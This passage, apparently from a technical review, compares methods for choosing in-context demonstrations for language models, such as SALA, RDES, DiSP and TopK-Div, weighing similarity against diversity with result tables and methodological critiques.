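Suppose the query has the sequence "select, arithmetic, remainder" and an example in the pool has "select, arithmetic, arithmetic, remainder". Both arithmetic steps in the example can match the single one in the query, so d is 0 and the similarity is 1.

In one query, Emma has $100, spends $8 a day for a week, and then withdraws as many $5 bills as possible. The amount left is $4, the remainder when $44 is divided by 5. When the list of operations included a remainder operation, SALA retrieved a question about toys left over after filling boxes, and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Without that operation, the query was reduced to a long run of arithmetic steps, SALA retrieved a question about scaling up a recipe, and the model answered $2.

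Ji and colleagues averaged accuracy over GSM8K, SVAMP (shorter arithmetic problems), CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. In the table, "determinant" is a selector that adds a determinantal point process to BERT similarity.

| Model | Random | Nearest neighbours | Determinant | SALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.4% | 80.3% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 82.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.4% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% |

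The gain was smaller but still present for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger 2026 model. Removing the task-specific operations lowered the average by 0.5 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Replacing the flexible alignment with exact matching of opening steps lowered it by 0.6 and 1.8 points, and making both changes lowered it by 2.1 and 2.9.

The sequences treat addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as the same operation, so the baker's question would match many problems that need quite different calculations. SALA also needs more computation than an embedding search, because a language model has to process the whole pool in advance and convert each new query before answering it.

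### Learning from right and wrong answers

A selector can also learn which demonstrations to choose by trial and error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Reinforcement Learning*, present such a method, called RDES. It adds demonstrations one at a time, taking into account the words of the query, the examples already chosen, the model's latest answer and the variety of labels in the prompt. After each choice it receives

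reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + λ × (D_new − D_old)

where D is the number of different labels in the prompt divided by k. Suppose k is 4 and the prompt has examples of two labels. Adding an example of a third label raises D from 0.50 to 0.75, so with λ = 0.4 and a correct answer the reward is 1.1. During training λ gradually shrinks, which shifts the emphasis from variety to accuracy.

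The main version uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each choice in each situation and updates an entry after every reward. Training therefore takes many calls to the language model.

D measures the variety of labels, not of texts or methods. This suits the paper's main task, sorting requests to assistants and banks into 54 to 150 types. D would mean little for arithmetic problems, where almost every example has a different answer.

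The researchers also tested RDES without its diversity mechanism. The averages below cover four closed models, including GPT-3.5, and eight open ones.

| Dataset | Closed, no diversity | Closed, RDES | Open, no diversity | Open, RDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 60.0% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 70.8% |
| CLINC150 | 77.0% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| HWU64 | 69.0% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 77.6% |
| LIU54 | 64.0% | 70.7% | 76.9% | 68.6% |

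Diversity raised the closed models' accuracy by about 8 points on average and lowered the open models' by about 1. Wang, Wu and colleagues mostly emphasise a larger gap, such as 60.0% versus 83.8% for closed models on BANKING77. The higher figure comes from a version that also uses chain of thought, so that gap combines the effects of diversity and chain of thought.

RDES beat random demonstrations by 14 to 37 points in these averages, but none of its ten baselines was plain nearest-neighbour selection. More seriously, the published training procedure draws its queries from the test set and calculates rewards from their correct labels. If the experiments followed this procedure, the scores overstate how well RDES would do on new queries.

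Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, train a selector by rewarding only improvements in accuracy. The selector chooses example images for a model that must give a new image a number, such as a person's age. With four demonstrations, the average error in age was 6.27 years, against 7.27 with nearest neighbours. The learned selector also did better on two sets of image-quality scores, but nearest neighbours did better on ratings of beauty in photographs and of facial attractiveness.

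Lee and colleagues conclude that learned selection helps when the answer is a fact, because varied examples show the model the whole scale, while matters of taste need only a similar example. This distinction is imperfect, since one of the image-quality datasets also consists of people's opinions. When the model estimated age, its error was 6.10 years with no demonstrations and 5.90 with one from the learned selector, but with four or more, every selection method did worse than no demonstrations.

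### Judging whole sets

Finding the best set of demonstrations is hard, but checking whether a given set will work may be easier. CASE, another method, also tests whole sets, but Wang, Yang and colleagues train small models to predict the result. Their method, DiSP, prepares for a classification task as follows:

1. For each training query, draw 20 random sets with one example of each label, and record which ones lead the language model to the correct answer.
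2. Sort the queries into four levels of difficulty by the share of sets that worked.
3. Train a small model, the router, to predict the level from the query alone.
4. For each level except the hardest, train a judge to predict whether a particular set will work for a particular query.

For a new query, DiSP draws random sets of demonstrations until the judge accepts one, up to a limit of 10, 20 or 30 depending on the difficulty level the router predicts. If the judge rejects them all, or the router predicts the hardest level, DiSP uses a random set and marks the query as risky.

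The limits come from a simple formula. If a share ρ of random sets work, the chance that at least one of K sets works is

1 − (1 − ρ)^K

With ρ = 0.1 and K = 30, this is about 96%. The judge must still recognise the set that works.

| Model | No demonstrations | Random | Word overlap (BM25) | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8% | 77.8% | 80.5% | 82.9% |

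These are averages over the five datasets in the first table. BM25 selects nearest neighbours by shared words. The paper's headline gain of up to 3.4 points is DiSP's lead over the best rival on TREC. The test sets seem to contain about 150 queries each, so that lead would be about five more correct answers. Averaged over the five datasets, its lead is 2.8 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen.

On TREC, DiSP raised Llama's score from 73.8% with random sets to 79.2%, but a selector that always found a working set for queries in the first two columns of the earlier table would score at least 92.5%.

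The speedup of up to 23 times is over SeDPO, a trained selector that took 157.6 minutes for training and testing, compared with 6.8 minutes for DiSP. DiSP was only twice as fast as Uprise, the fastest of the other trained selectors. The timing comparison left out BM25, which needs no training. DiSP has to repeat its preparation for each new language model, and usually when the pool or the prompt format changes.

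DiSP's risk marks are reliable but rare. It marked 2.2% of queries, and 88.3% of these belonged to the hardest level. That level averaged about 17% of queries across the ten combinations of model and dataset, so DiSP marked only around one in nine of the hardest queries.

### Relevance and diversity inside the model

DiSP's judge for the third level uses the language model's own internal vectors, which may reveal more about a set than a separate encoder can. *Affinity and Diversity* (Kato, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses such vectors to measure relevance and diversity directly, with Llama 3 8B and ten classification datasets.

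Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Some of them, called induction heads, help the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. Kato and colleagues selected the head that paid most attention to the correct labels among the demonstrations. From it they took a vector q for the end of the query and a vector dᵢ for the label of each demonstration, and defined

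affinity = (1/k) Σᵢ cos(q, dᵢ)

diversity = (1/k) × (total variance of d₁, …, d_k)

Each test query received one random set of demonstrations. The queries were then sorted by affinity or diversity and divided into groups of 30, and each group's average affinity or diversity was compared with its accuracy. Groups with higher affinity tended to be more accurate, with a positive rank correlation across the tasks.

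A flexible curve fitted to diversity explained much of the variation in accuracy on nearly every task. The curve may rise and fall, so a good fit does not mean that more diversity is better. Each dataset also had only 512 test queries, split into about 17 groups, and a flexible curve can follow chance differences among so few points. On SST-2 with 16 demonstrations, the simpler rank correlation between diversity and accuracy was positive.

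Kato and colleagues compared different queries, not different demonstration sets for the same query. High affinity may therefore indicate an easy query that the model would have answered correctly anyway. Testing several sets on each query would show whether raising affinity or diversity improves the answer. They left a selection method based on the two measures to future work. Such a method could be slow because scoring a set means running most of its prompt through part of the language model.

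### Better balance or better relevance

In the IDS and SALA experiments, adding a diversity rule to ordinary text similarity lowered average accuracy. Compared with nearest neighbours, MMR scored 0.8 points lower with GPT-3.5, and the determinant method scored 0.6 to 1.0 points lower with the three models in the SALA tests. Changing the similarity measure raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points. SALA does not reward diversity, and its ablations change only how it measures relevance. Its demonstrations may still cover varied topics, because it ignores topic when matching.

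This agrees with the results for CEIL, whose trained encoder did almost as well with plain nearest-neighbour selection as with determinant-based selection. But a new relevance signal does not always help. Qin and colleagues also tested Skill-KNN, which searches using a description of the skills a query needs. It averaged 67.7%, slightly below ordinary nearest-neighbour selection.

RDES is the only one of these selectors tested with its diversity term removed, and the term helped some groups of models and hurt others. Lee and colleagues' selector chose more varied images than nearest-neighbour selection did, but the people in them were also closer to the query in age, so either difference could explain its success. DiSP and random selection both use one example of each label, so DiSP's lead must come from its judge, which may be selecting for relevance, diversity or something else.

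A clearer test would search for demonstrations with the question in one condition and a draft solution in another, run each with and without a diversity penalty, and allow the same number of model calls in every condition. Xiao and colleagues came close to this when they embedded the correct program, which halved the benefit of diversity.

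## Which tasks and models favour similarity or diversity

Varied demonstrations beat the nearest neighbours on some tasks but not others. Xiao and colleagues compared random selection, nearest neighbours, Div and TopK-Div on nine datasets. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024, with four or eight demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the same dataset as the queries, except for GSM-Plus-Mini, a set of modified GSM8K problems, where they came from GSM8K's training questions.

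Random selection and Div depend on chance, so Xiao and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds. Nearest neighbours and TopK-Div always pick the same examples for a query, so the researchers averaged their results over ten orderings of the demonstrations. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations.

| Dataset | Task | Random | Div | Nearest neighbours | TopK-Div |
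|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 91.3% | 91.5% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Amazon | Shopping reviews | 96.4% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Easy | School science, multiple choice | 84.7% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge, multiple choice | 71.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 82.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| GSM-Plus-Mini | Modified word problems | 66.9% | 66.9% | 65.3% | 66.1% |
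| GeoQuery | Database queries about US geography | 12.5% | 33.8% | 62.8% | 71.1% |
| SQuAD | Questions about a passage | 76.0% | 75.7% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| SCIQ | Science questions with a passage | 74.0% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.9% |

### Which gaps exceed the noise

The standard deviation across the ten runs behind each score was usually below 1 point, but about 2 on GeoQuery. Three gaps are much larger than this variation: TopK-Div's lead of 8.3 points over nearest neighbours on GeoQuery, nearest neighbours' lead of 2.6 over Div on SST-2, and random selection's lead of 2.4 over nearest neighbours on SQuAD. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods differ by half a point, or about seven problems out of 1,319, which is about as much as a single method varies between runs.

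All ten runs used the same test questions, so their spread does not include variation from the choice of questions. At 75% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this variation adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to each score, although some of it cancels when two methods are compared on the same questions.

The three large gaps are in the same direction for all three models, with both four and eight demonstrations. On GeoQuery, TopK-Div beats nearest neighbours by 5.3 to 11.3 points. On SST-2, nearest neighbours beat Div by 0.7 to 2.6 points. On SQuAD, random selection beats nearest neighbours by anywhere from almost nothing to 2.4 points.

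### Whether harder tasks need diversity

Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps most on challenging tasks, by which they mean reading, mathematics and code. GeoQuery is the clearest example, but it is also the dataset where relevance matters most. Random demonstrations scored 50 points below nearest neighbours on it, and TopK-Div scored highest by adding some diversity to a relevant set.

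On SQuAD, by contrast, random selection did best, and TopK-Div did no better than nearest neighbours. If redundancy had been the problem, TopK-Div should have helped, so random selection's gain seems to come from giving up similarity to the query.

The mathematics results hardly support the claim. On GSM-Plus-Mini, Div scored higher than nearest neighbours with Llama but lower with Gemma and Mistral. Xiao and colleagues also tried a purely diverse method that takes one example from each of k clusters. With four demonstrations, it raised Llama's GSM8K score from 82.0% with nearest neighbours to 83.9%, but lowered Mistral's from 49.3% to 43.9%. This method uses the same few examples for every query, so one unlucky set can affect the whole test.

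It is also unclear what makes a task hard. Llama scored lower on CommonsenseQA than on SQuAD, yet Xiao and colleagues treat reading comprehension, which SQuAD tests, as the harder task.

They tested the idea more directly by varying α, the weight that TopK-Div gives to relevance, with two smaller models on six datasets. Average accuracy was higher with α from 0.6 to 1.0 than with α from 0.1 to 0.5 on SST-2 (by 0.42 points) and Amazon (0.22), and lower on SCIQ (0.53) and SQuAD (0.35). The order fits their claim, but the differences are tiny. On SQuAD, a higher α was slightly better with four demonstrations and worse with eight.

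How much the model must learn from the prompt may be a better guide to choosing between similarity and diversity than the difficulty of the task. Llama answered 42.3% of the SQuAD questions with no demonstrations and 68.6% with a single random one, a gain that Xiao and colleagues attribute largely to seeing the answer format. On GeoQuery, one random demonstration gave 2.6%, while the nearest neighbour gave 37.1%. The model has to learn how to write these database queries from the examples, so it needs relevant demonstrations that together show all the parts of the query.

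### Easy and hard questions

Xiao and colleagues also looked for an effect of question difficulty within a dataset. They fine-tuned a model on the training questions and called a test question easy if this model answered it correctly without demonstrations, and hard otherwise. They compared the two selectors on each group, using four demonstrations. For SQuAD, they used the fine-tuned Gemma model to sort the questions for both models.

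| Dataset | Model | Easy, nearest neighbours | Easy, TopK-Div | Hard, nearest neighbours | Hard, TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Gemma-2-9B | 72.1% | 77.9% | 56.3% | 67.1% |
| GeoQuery | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 83.7% | 51.5% | 62.1% |
| SQuAD | Gemma-2-9B | 83.0% | 82.7% | 20.0% | 23.7% |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 79.7% | 24.4% | 25.2% |

On GeoQuery, diversity improved results about twice as much on hard questions as on easy ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since harder questions need more parts covered. But the hard group also had more errors to correct, and relative to the number of errors, diversity helped both groups almost equally. TopK-Div removed about 21% of the errors on easy questions with both models, and 25% (Gemma) and 22% (Llama) of those on hard questions.

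The SQuAD result is much weaker. The percentages imply that only 135 of the 1,000 questions were hard, so TopK-Div gained five correct answers with Gemma and one with Llama. On the easy questions, it lost three with Gemma and twelve with Llama.

### Removing irrelevant text from SQuAD

Nearest-neighbour selection did worse than random selection on SQuAD even with a single demonstration. Redundancy between demonstrations cannot explain that result, so something else must be wrong with the examples it picks. Xiao and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text in the passages was the cause, so they had DeepSeek-R1 cut whatever did not bear on the answer. This removed between half and two thirds of the text, but the paper's two descriptions of the amount conflict.

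The table shows how far random selection led nearest neighbours before and after trimming the passages in both the pool and the test.

| Model | Demonstrations | Random's lead, original text | Random's lead, trimmed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
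| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

With eight demonstrations, the lead shrank for Llama and Gemma but grew for Mistral. Irrelevant text seems to explain much of why nearest neighbours did worse. It may have led the encoder to match passages on the wrong content, or distracted the model when it read a similar passage. Trimming removes both problems, so the test cannot separate them.

Xiao and colleagues see this as evidence that diversity has a value beyond coverage. The one-demonstration results suggest a simpler explanation, that similarity was a poor measure of usefulness here and random selection did not rely on it. Trimming can diagnose the problem but is not a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the answer to the query.

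### Studies that favour similarity

An earlier and larger comparison found a clear advantage for similarity. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 GPT and OPT models, with about 125 million to 30 billion weights, on 15 classification and 9 multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Choosing nearest neighbours worked best, by a wide margin in classification. Taking one example from each of 16 clusters came second, followed by random selection. Choosing the examples whose text was least probable under the model came last.

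A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had a higher average classification score with similar demonstrations than the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX had with random ones. This suggests that much of the answer came from the similar demonstrations, since a model can do well at classification just by repeating their most common label. Accuracy fell on almost every dataset tested when Margatina and colleagues gave the similar demonstrations random labels, which is consistent with this explanation.

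These findings and those of Xiao and colleagues both favour similarity for classifying text, so they conflict less than they seem to. Margatina and colleagues tested no tasks that require a written solution, and their method for choosing diverse demonstrations did not use the query. They also did not try a rule like TopK-Div that selects for both similarity and diversity.

Whether similarity or diversity works better can also depend on the experimental setup. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, given ten demonstrations, scored 85.5% on SST-2 with similarity-based selection and 76.3% with a diversity-based method. Xiao and colleagues tested a Gemma-2-2B model on the same dataset with eight demonstrations and got 92.2% with nearest neighbours and 92.4% with TopK-Div.

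Shu and Du (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for LLM In-Context Learning*, compared six selection methods against choosing demonstrations at random on Llama-3-8B. LLM Retriever and UPRISE train a model to find useful examples. CBDS picks examples that best identify the task. The two RD methods come from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* and differ in whether the label follows the input (direct) or precedes it (channel). The results below are for ten demonstrations.

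| Method | MRPC (paraphrases) | QNLI (does a text answer a question) | SST-2 | CommonsenseQA | SWAG (likely continuations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.1% | 47.9% | 91.3% | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.0% | 70.8% | 92.3% | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| LLM Retriever | 75.9% | 72.9% | 93.6% | 52.8% | 64.9% |
| UPRISE | 75.9% | 81.8% | 92.4% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| CBDS | 78.8% | 54.4% | 93.5% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
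| RD-direct | 34.2% | 35.9% | 94.6% | 43.1% | 57.3% |
| RD-channel | 45.3% | 44.9% | 79.3% | 56.6% | 51.8% |

CBDS barely beat random selection on SWAG, and both RD methods did much worse than random selection on MRPC. MRPC and QNLI have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores near 35% suggest a problem with the prompt format or the scoring rather than poor examples. The random baseline is also suspiciously low on CommonsenseQA, where Xiao and colleagues got 71.2% from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

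The methods did not all run on the same software, which may explain some of the odd results. The fairest comparison is between nearest-neighbour and random selection, which used the same software. Nearest-neighbour selection did better in all 20 combinations of dataset and number of demonstrations. None of the six methods explicitly rewards diversity, so Shu and Du show that relevance can help, but not whether adding diversity would help further.

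Similarity is less useful in tasks where a model has to act step by step. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) tested 60 sets of five demonstrations on each of seven such tasks. The average correlation between a set's similarity to the test scenes and its success rate was only 0.10. However, each success rate came from only ten attempts, and most of the variation between sets was noise, which would hide part of any real relationship.

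### Larger models

Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests on models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The table shows three gaps in percentage points, all measured with four demonstrations.

| Model | SST-2: nearest neighbours over random | GeoQuery: TopK-Div over nearest neighbours | SQuAD: random over nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.0 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
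| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.7 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.1 | 9.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.8 | 11.4 | 2.1 |

Larger models needed less help from similar demonstrations to classify film reviews, which they already did well with random ones. The other two gaps did not shrink as models grew. On GeoQuery, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to learn the form of the queries from the prompt, and diverse demonstrations helped it more than the smaller Llama models.

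The two strongest models in the study took only the mathematics tests, with four demonstrations.

| Model | Dataset | Random | Nearest neighbours | Div | TopK-Div |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.0% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | PRM800K | 68.4% | 66.6% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GSM8K | 96.1% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PRM800K | 85.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.8% |

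In Xiao and colleagues' results for PRM800K, nearest neighbours beat Div by ten of 500 problems with DeepSeek-V3, although the paper says Div won throughout. Div led by 23 problems with GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3's four scores differ by at most 0.7 points.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

The choice of selector must matter less as the prompt includes more of the pool, because every selector returns the same set once the prompt contains the whole pool. Before that point, nearest-neighbour selection runs out of close matches and starts adding examples that are little better than random ones.

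In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 demonstrations. On a version of TREC with 50 question types, accuracy with nearest-neighbour selection hardly changed after 50 demonstrations, while accuracy with random selection kept improving. On entailment, school mathematics and choosing software tools, random selection came close to nearest-neighbour selection or beat it.

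Long prompts also make relevance expensive. If the first part of the prompt is the same for every query, the system can store its calculations and reuse them. Nearest-neighbour selection changes the whole prompt each time. Golchin and colleagues therefore combined a large fixed set of demonstrations with the 20 nearest neighbours of each query. If the prompt has n tokens in total, of which c are in the fixed part, the costs are roughly proportional to

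nearest neighbours: n²

mixture: c(n − c) + (n − c)²

Suppose the query and 200 demonstrations are each 100 tokens long. Then n is 20,100 and c is 18,000. Nearest-neighbour selection takes about 404 million units of computation, and the mixture takes about 42 million, about a tenth as much.

Combining nearest neighbours with a fixed set of demonstrations worked as well as nearest neighbours alone on the tasks where those did best, and better on entailment and tool choice. On tool choice, nearest neighbours alone barely improved on a prompt with no demonstrations. Random demonstrations did help, but less than the mixture. The fixed set could be random or chosen from clusters for diversity, and neither version was consistently better. A long prompt may therefore have room for both relevant and varied demonstrations, which would reduce the trade-off between them.

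Selection can still matter with many demonstrations. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.6% on the entailment dataset MNLI with 128 random examples and 77.3% with 128 selected ones. On three other datasets, selection gained at most 2 points. With 1,024 demonstrations, the gains were generally smaller. More examples did not always help, since the MNLI score with random examples fell to 55.1%.

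Chung and colleagues found that similar examples often did worse on reasoning tasks. They suggest that a long set of worked solutions should form a smooth learning sequence, which would make the order of the examples more important than how closely each one matches the query.

### Models that do well without demonstrations

If a model gains nothing from demonstrations, no selector can help much. Cheng and colleagues compared seven selectors on GSM8K and MATH, including random selection, nearest neighbours, MMR and a determinantal point process. With any of these selectors, most recent models other than Llama-3.2-1B did no better with eight demonstrations than with none, and the few gains were around 0.2 points. GPT-4o also gained almost nothing from demonstrations on GSM8K in the ECHO experiments.

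Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations. As evidence, they report that replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy. But their error counts suggest that the prompt still has an effect. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without demonstrations. Adding eight demonstrations corrected 92 of those answers but made 91 others wrong, leaving 182 errors. Random sampling cannot explain these changes, because the model always chose the most likely next token, but any small change in the prompt's wording might have a similar effect.

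Results for reasoning models are similar. *Process In-Context Learning* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using one demonstration, and averaged the results over GSM8K, MATH500 and two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

| Prompt | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 77.7% | 67.8% |
| Random | 76.6% | 62.2% |
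| Nearest neighbour | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| Inserted during reasoning | 83.0% | 72.7% |

Random selection beat similarity with the first model and lost to it with the second. Most of the difference comes from the two competitions, which, judging by their scores, have only 40 and 30 problems. On the two larger datasets, the methods' average scores differ by less than a point with either model. Both methods did worse on average than using no demonstration, as *From Harm to Help* also found for reasoning models.

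The last row is Gao and colleagues' own method. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "maybe", the method pauses generation and prompts the model to describe the difficulty. It then inserts an example chosen to match both the question and that description. Reasoning models may therefore still benefit from a relevant example if it addresses the step causing trouble. The extra reflection also takes more computation, which may account for some of the gain. Because the method inserts a single example, it can't test the effect of diversity.

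The newest model with a published comparison of relevance and diversity appears to be DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026. In the SALA experiments, nearest neighbours still beat random demonstrations by 2.4 points, but adding diversity brought no further gain. Those experiments covered only arithmetic, general knowledge and yes-or-no questions, not tasks like GeoQuery, where diversity had helped most.

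## Whether diversity makes prompts more robust

Most of the comparisons so far concern average accuracy, not robustness. Auto-CoT tolerates wrong demonstrations, and voting over several prompts brings gains. Both are forms of robustness, but neither shows whether one diverse prompt gives steadier answers than one prompt of near neighbours. Few experiments test this, and they use different measures.

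### Four measures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, define two measures from a grid of scores. Take M sets of demonstrations, put each set in P different orders, and let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy of set i in order j. If SD is the standard deviation, then

selection spread = (1/P) Σⱼ SD(a₁ⱼ, …, a_Mⱼ)

order spread = (1/M) Σᵢ SD(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ_P)

Selection spread measures how much scores vary between different sets in the same order, and order spread measures how much they vary between different orders of the same set. So that different sets can have "the same order", Li and colleagues sort every set by a fixed rule and then apply the same shuffle to each. If one set scores 80% and 82% in two orders, and another scores 74% and 76% in the same two orders, the order spread is 1.4 points and the selection spread is 4.2.

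For distribution shift, the natural measure is a difference:

shift loss = accuracy with matching demonstrations − accuracy with demonstrations from elsewhere

A selector can have a small shift loss merely because its accuracy was already low with matching demonstrations, so both accuracies matter as well as the difference between them.

The last measure looks at individual answers. If D and D′ are two prompts that differ only in their demonstrations, and there are N queries, then

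flip share = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(answerᵢ(D) ≠ answerᵢ(D′))

Suppose a new set of demonstrations turns 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but at least 12% of the answers flip. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K, where demonstrations corrected about as many of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as they made wrong.

Averages are especially good at hiding flips when each query has its own demonstrations, because chance changes on different queries mostly cancel. Suppose query i is right with probability pᵢ over random orders, independently of the other queries. The variance of the overall accuracy is then Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N². The expected share of queries that change between right and wrong from one order to another is 2Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so

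share that change = 2 × N × SD²

With 1,000 queries and a standard deviation of half a point (0.005), about 5% of the results change every time somebody shuffles the demonstrations.

### Stable averages, changed answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured this kind of cancellation in recent models. They varied irrelevant text placed before the question, not demonstrations. The main experiment used ten 10,000-token texts of random letter strings and up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice after each text.

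Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of right answers to question i when the text is present. The researchers define

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

This differs slightly from a flip share because it compares two success rates instead of two single answers. They also report the average loss on the 10% of questions where it was largest.

Chance alone produces some instability. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling answers given without added text, then subtracted it. The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with reasoning turned off.

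| Model | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but it lost nearly 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, its instability fell to 1.3 and its loss on the worst tenth fell to 6.4. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero between two models' changes, so a list of fragile queries for one model is of little use for another.

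In one variant, the added text was a conversation in which GPT-5.4 had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark, much like a prompt with random demonstrations and answers written by the model. This text caused the most instability on both benchmarks where the researchers compared four kinds of text. They suggest that it disturbs the model more because its format resembles the task. So demonstrations probably cause flips too, but the experiment did not compare similar questions with varied ones.

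Standard statistical tests can miss such flips. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports an analysis of variance in which the number of demonstrations had no significant effect on three datasets and a tiny effect on a fourth, MMLU. But that analysis tests for a change in the average score, so it would detect nothing if adding demonstrations corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

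### How much order matters

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and general knowledge, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each and 500 test questions per dataset. The spread averaged 2.25 points across different sets of demonstrations and 1.97 points across different orders. Some of the models are listed below.

| Model | Order spread | Selection spread |
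|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the order of demonstrations matters about as much as which ones are selected. The difference was clearer on GSM8K, where selection produced a spread of 2.2 points and order produced 1.4.

Both figures include the effect of how well a particular order happens to suit a particular set. If no order is good for every set, the sets' averages differ by a standard deviation of only about √(2.25² − 1.97²), or 1.1 points. This estimate is rough because the two figures are averages over many models and datasets. But it suggests that someone who compares two selectors using only one order for each can easily mistake a lucky order for a better set.

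The effect of order can be much larger with few demonstrations. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports that classification accuracy varied by about 17 points across the six possible orders of three demonstrations. The best order differed between queries and between models. Li and colleagues could find a good order by testing many orders on about 250 labelled questions, but the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than average on another.

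Adding demonstrations does not necessarily make a prompt more robust. Chung and colleagues measured the standard deviation over five orders of the demonstrations and found that it stayed low on classification but grew with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks. They used Qwen2.5-14B for classification and Qwen3-14B for reasoning, so the change of model may explain part of the difference.

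### Diversity and order

Ye and colleagues ran code-davinci-002 on five shuffled orders of each query's demonstrations, using one pool per dataset. The number in brackets is the reported spread over the five orders.

| Dataset | Random | Nearest neighbours | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.4% (1.3) | 68.6% (0.7) | 69.4% (1.0) |
| ECQA | 74.1% (0.5) | 75.4% (0.5) | 77.8% (0.7) |
| E-SNLI | 74.0% (1.2) | 75.9% (1.1) | 77.8% (0.9) |

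MMR had the highest mean on all three datasets. Its spread across five orders was larger than that of nearest neighbours on GSM8K and ECQA and smaller on E-SNLI. Ye and colleagues call the bracketed figures variances, though they may be standard deviations. Either way, five orders are too few to tell the two methods' spreads apart. With five values per method, one standard deviation must be about three times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

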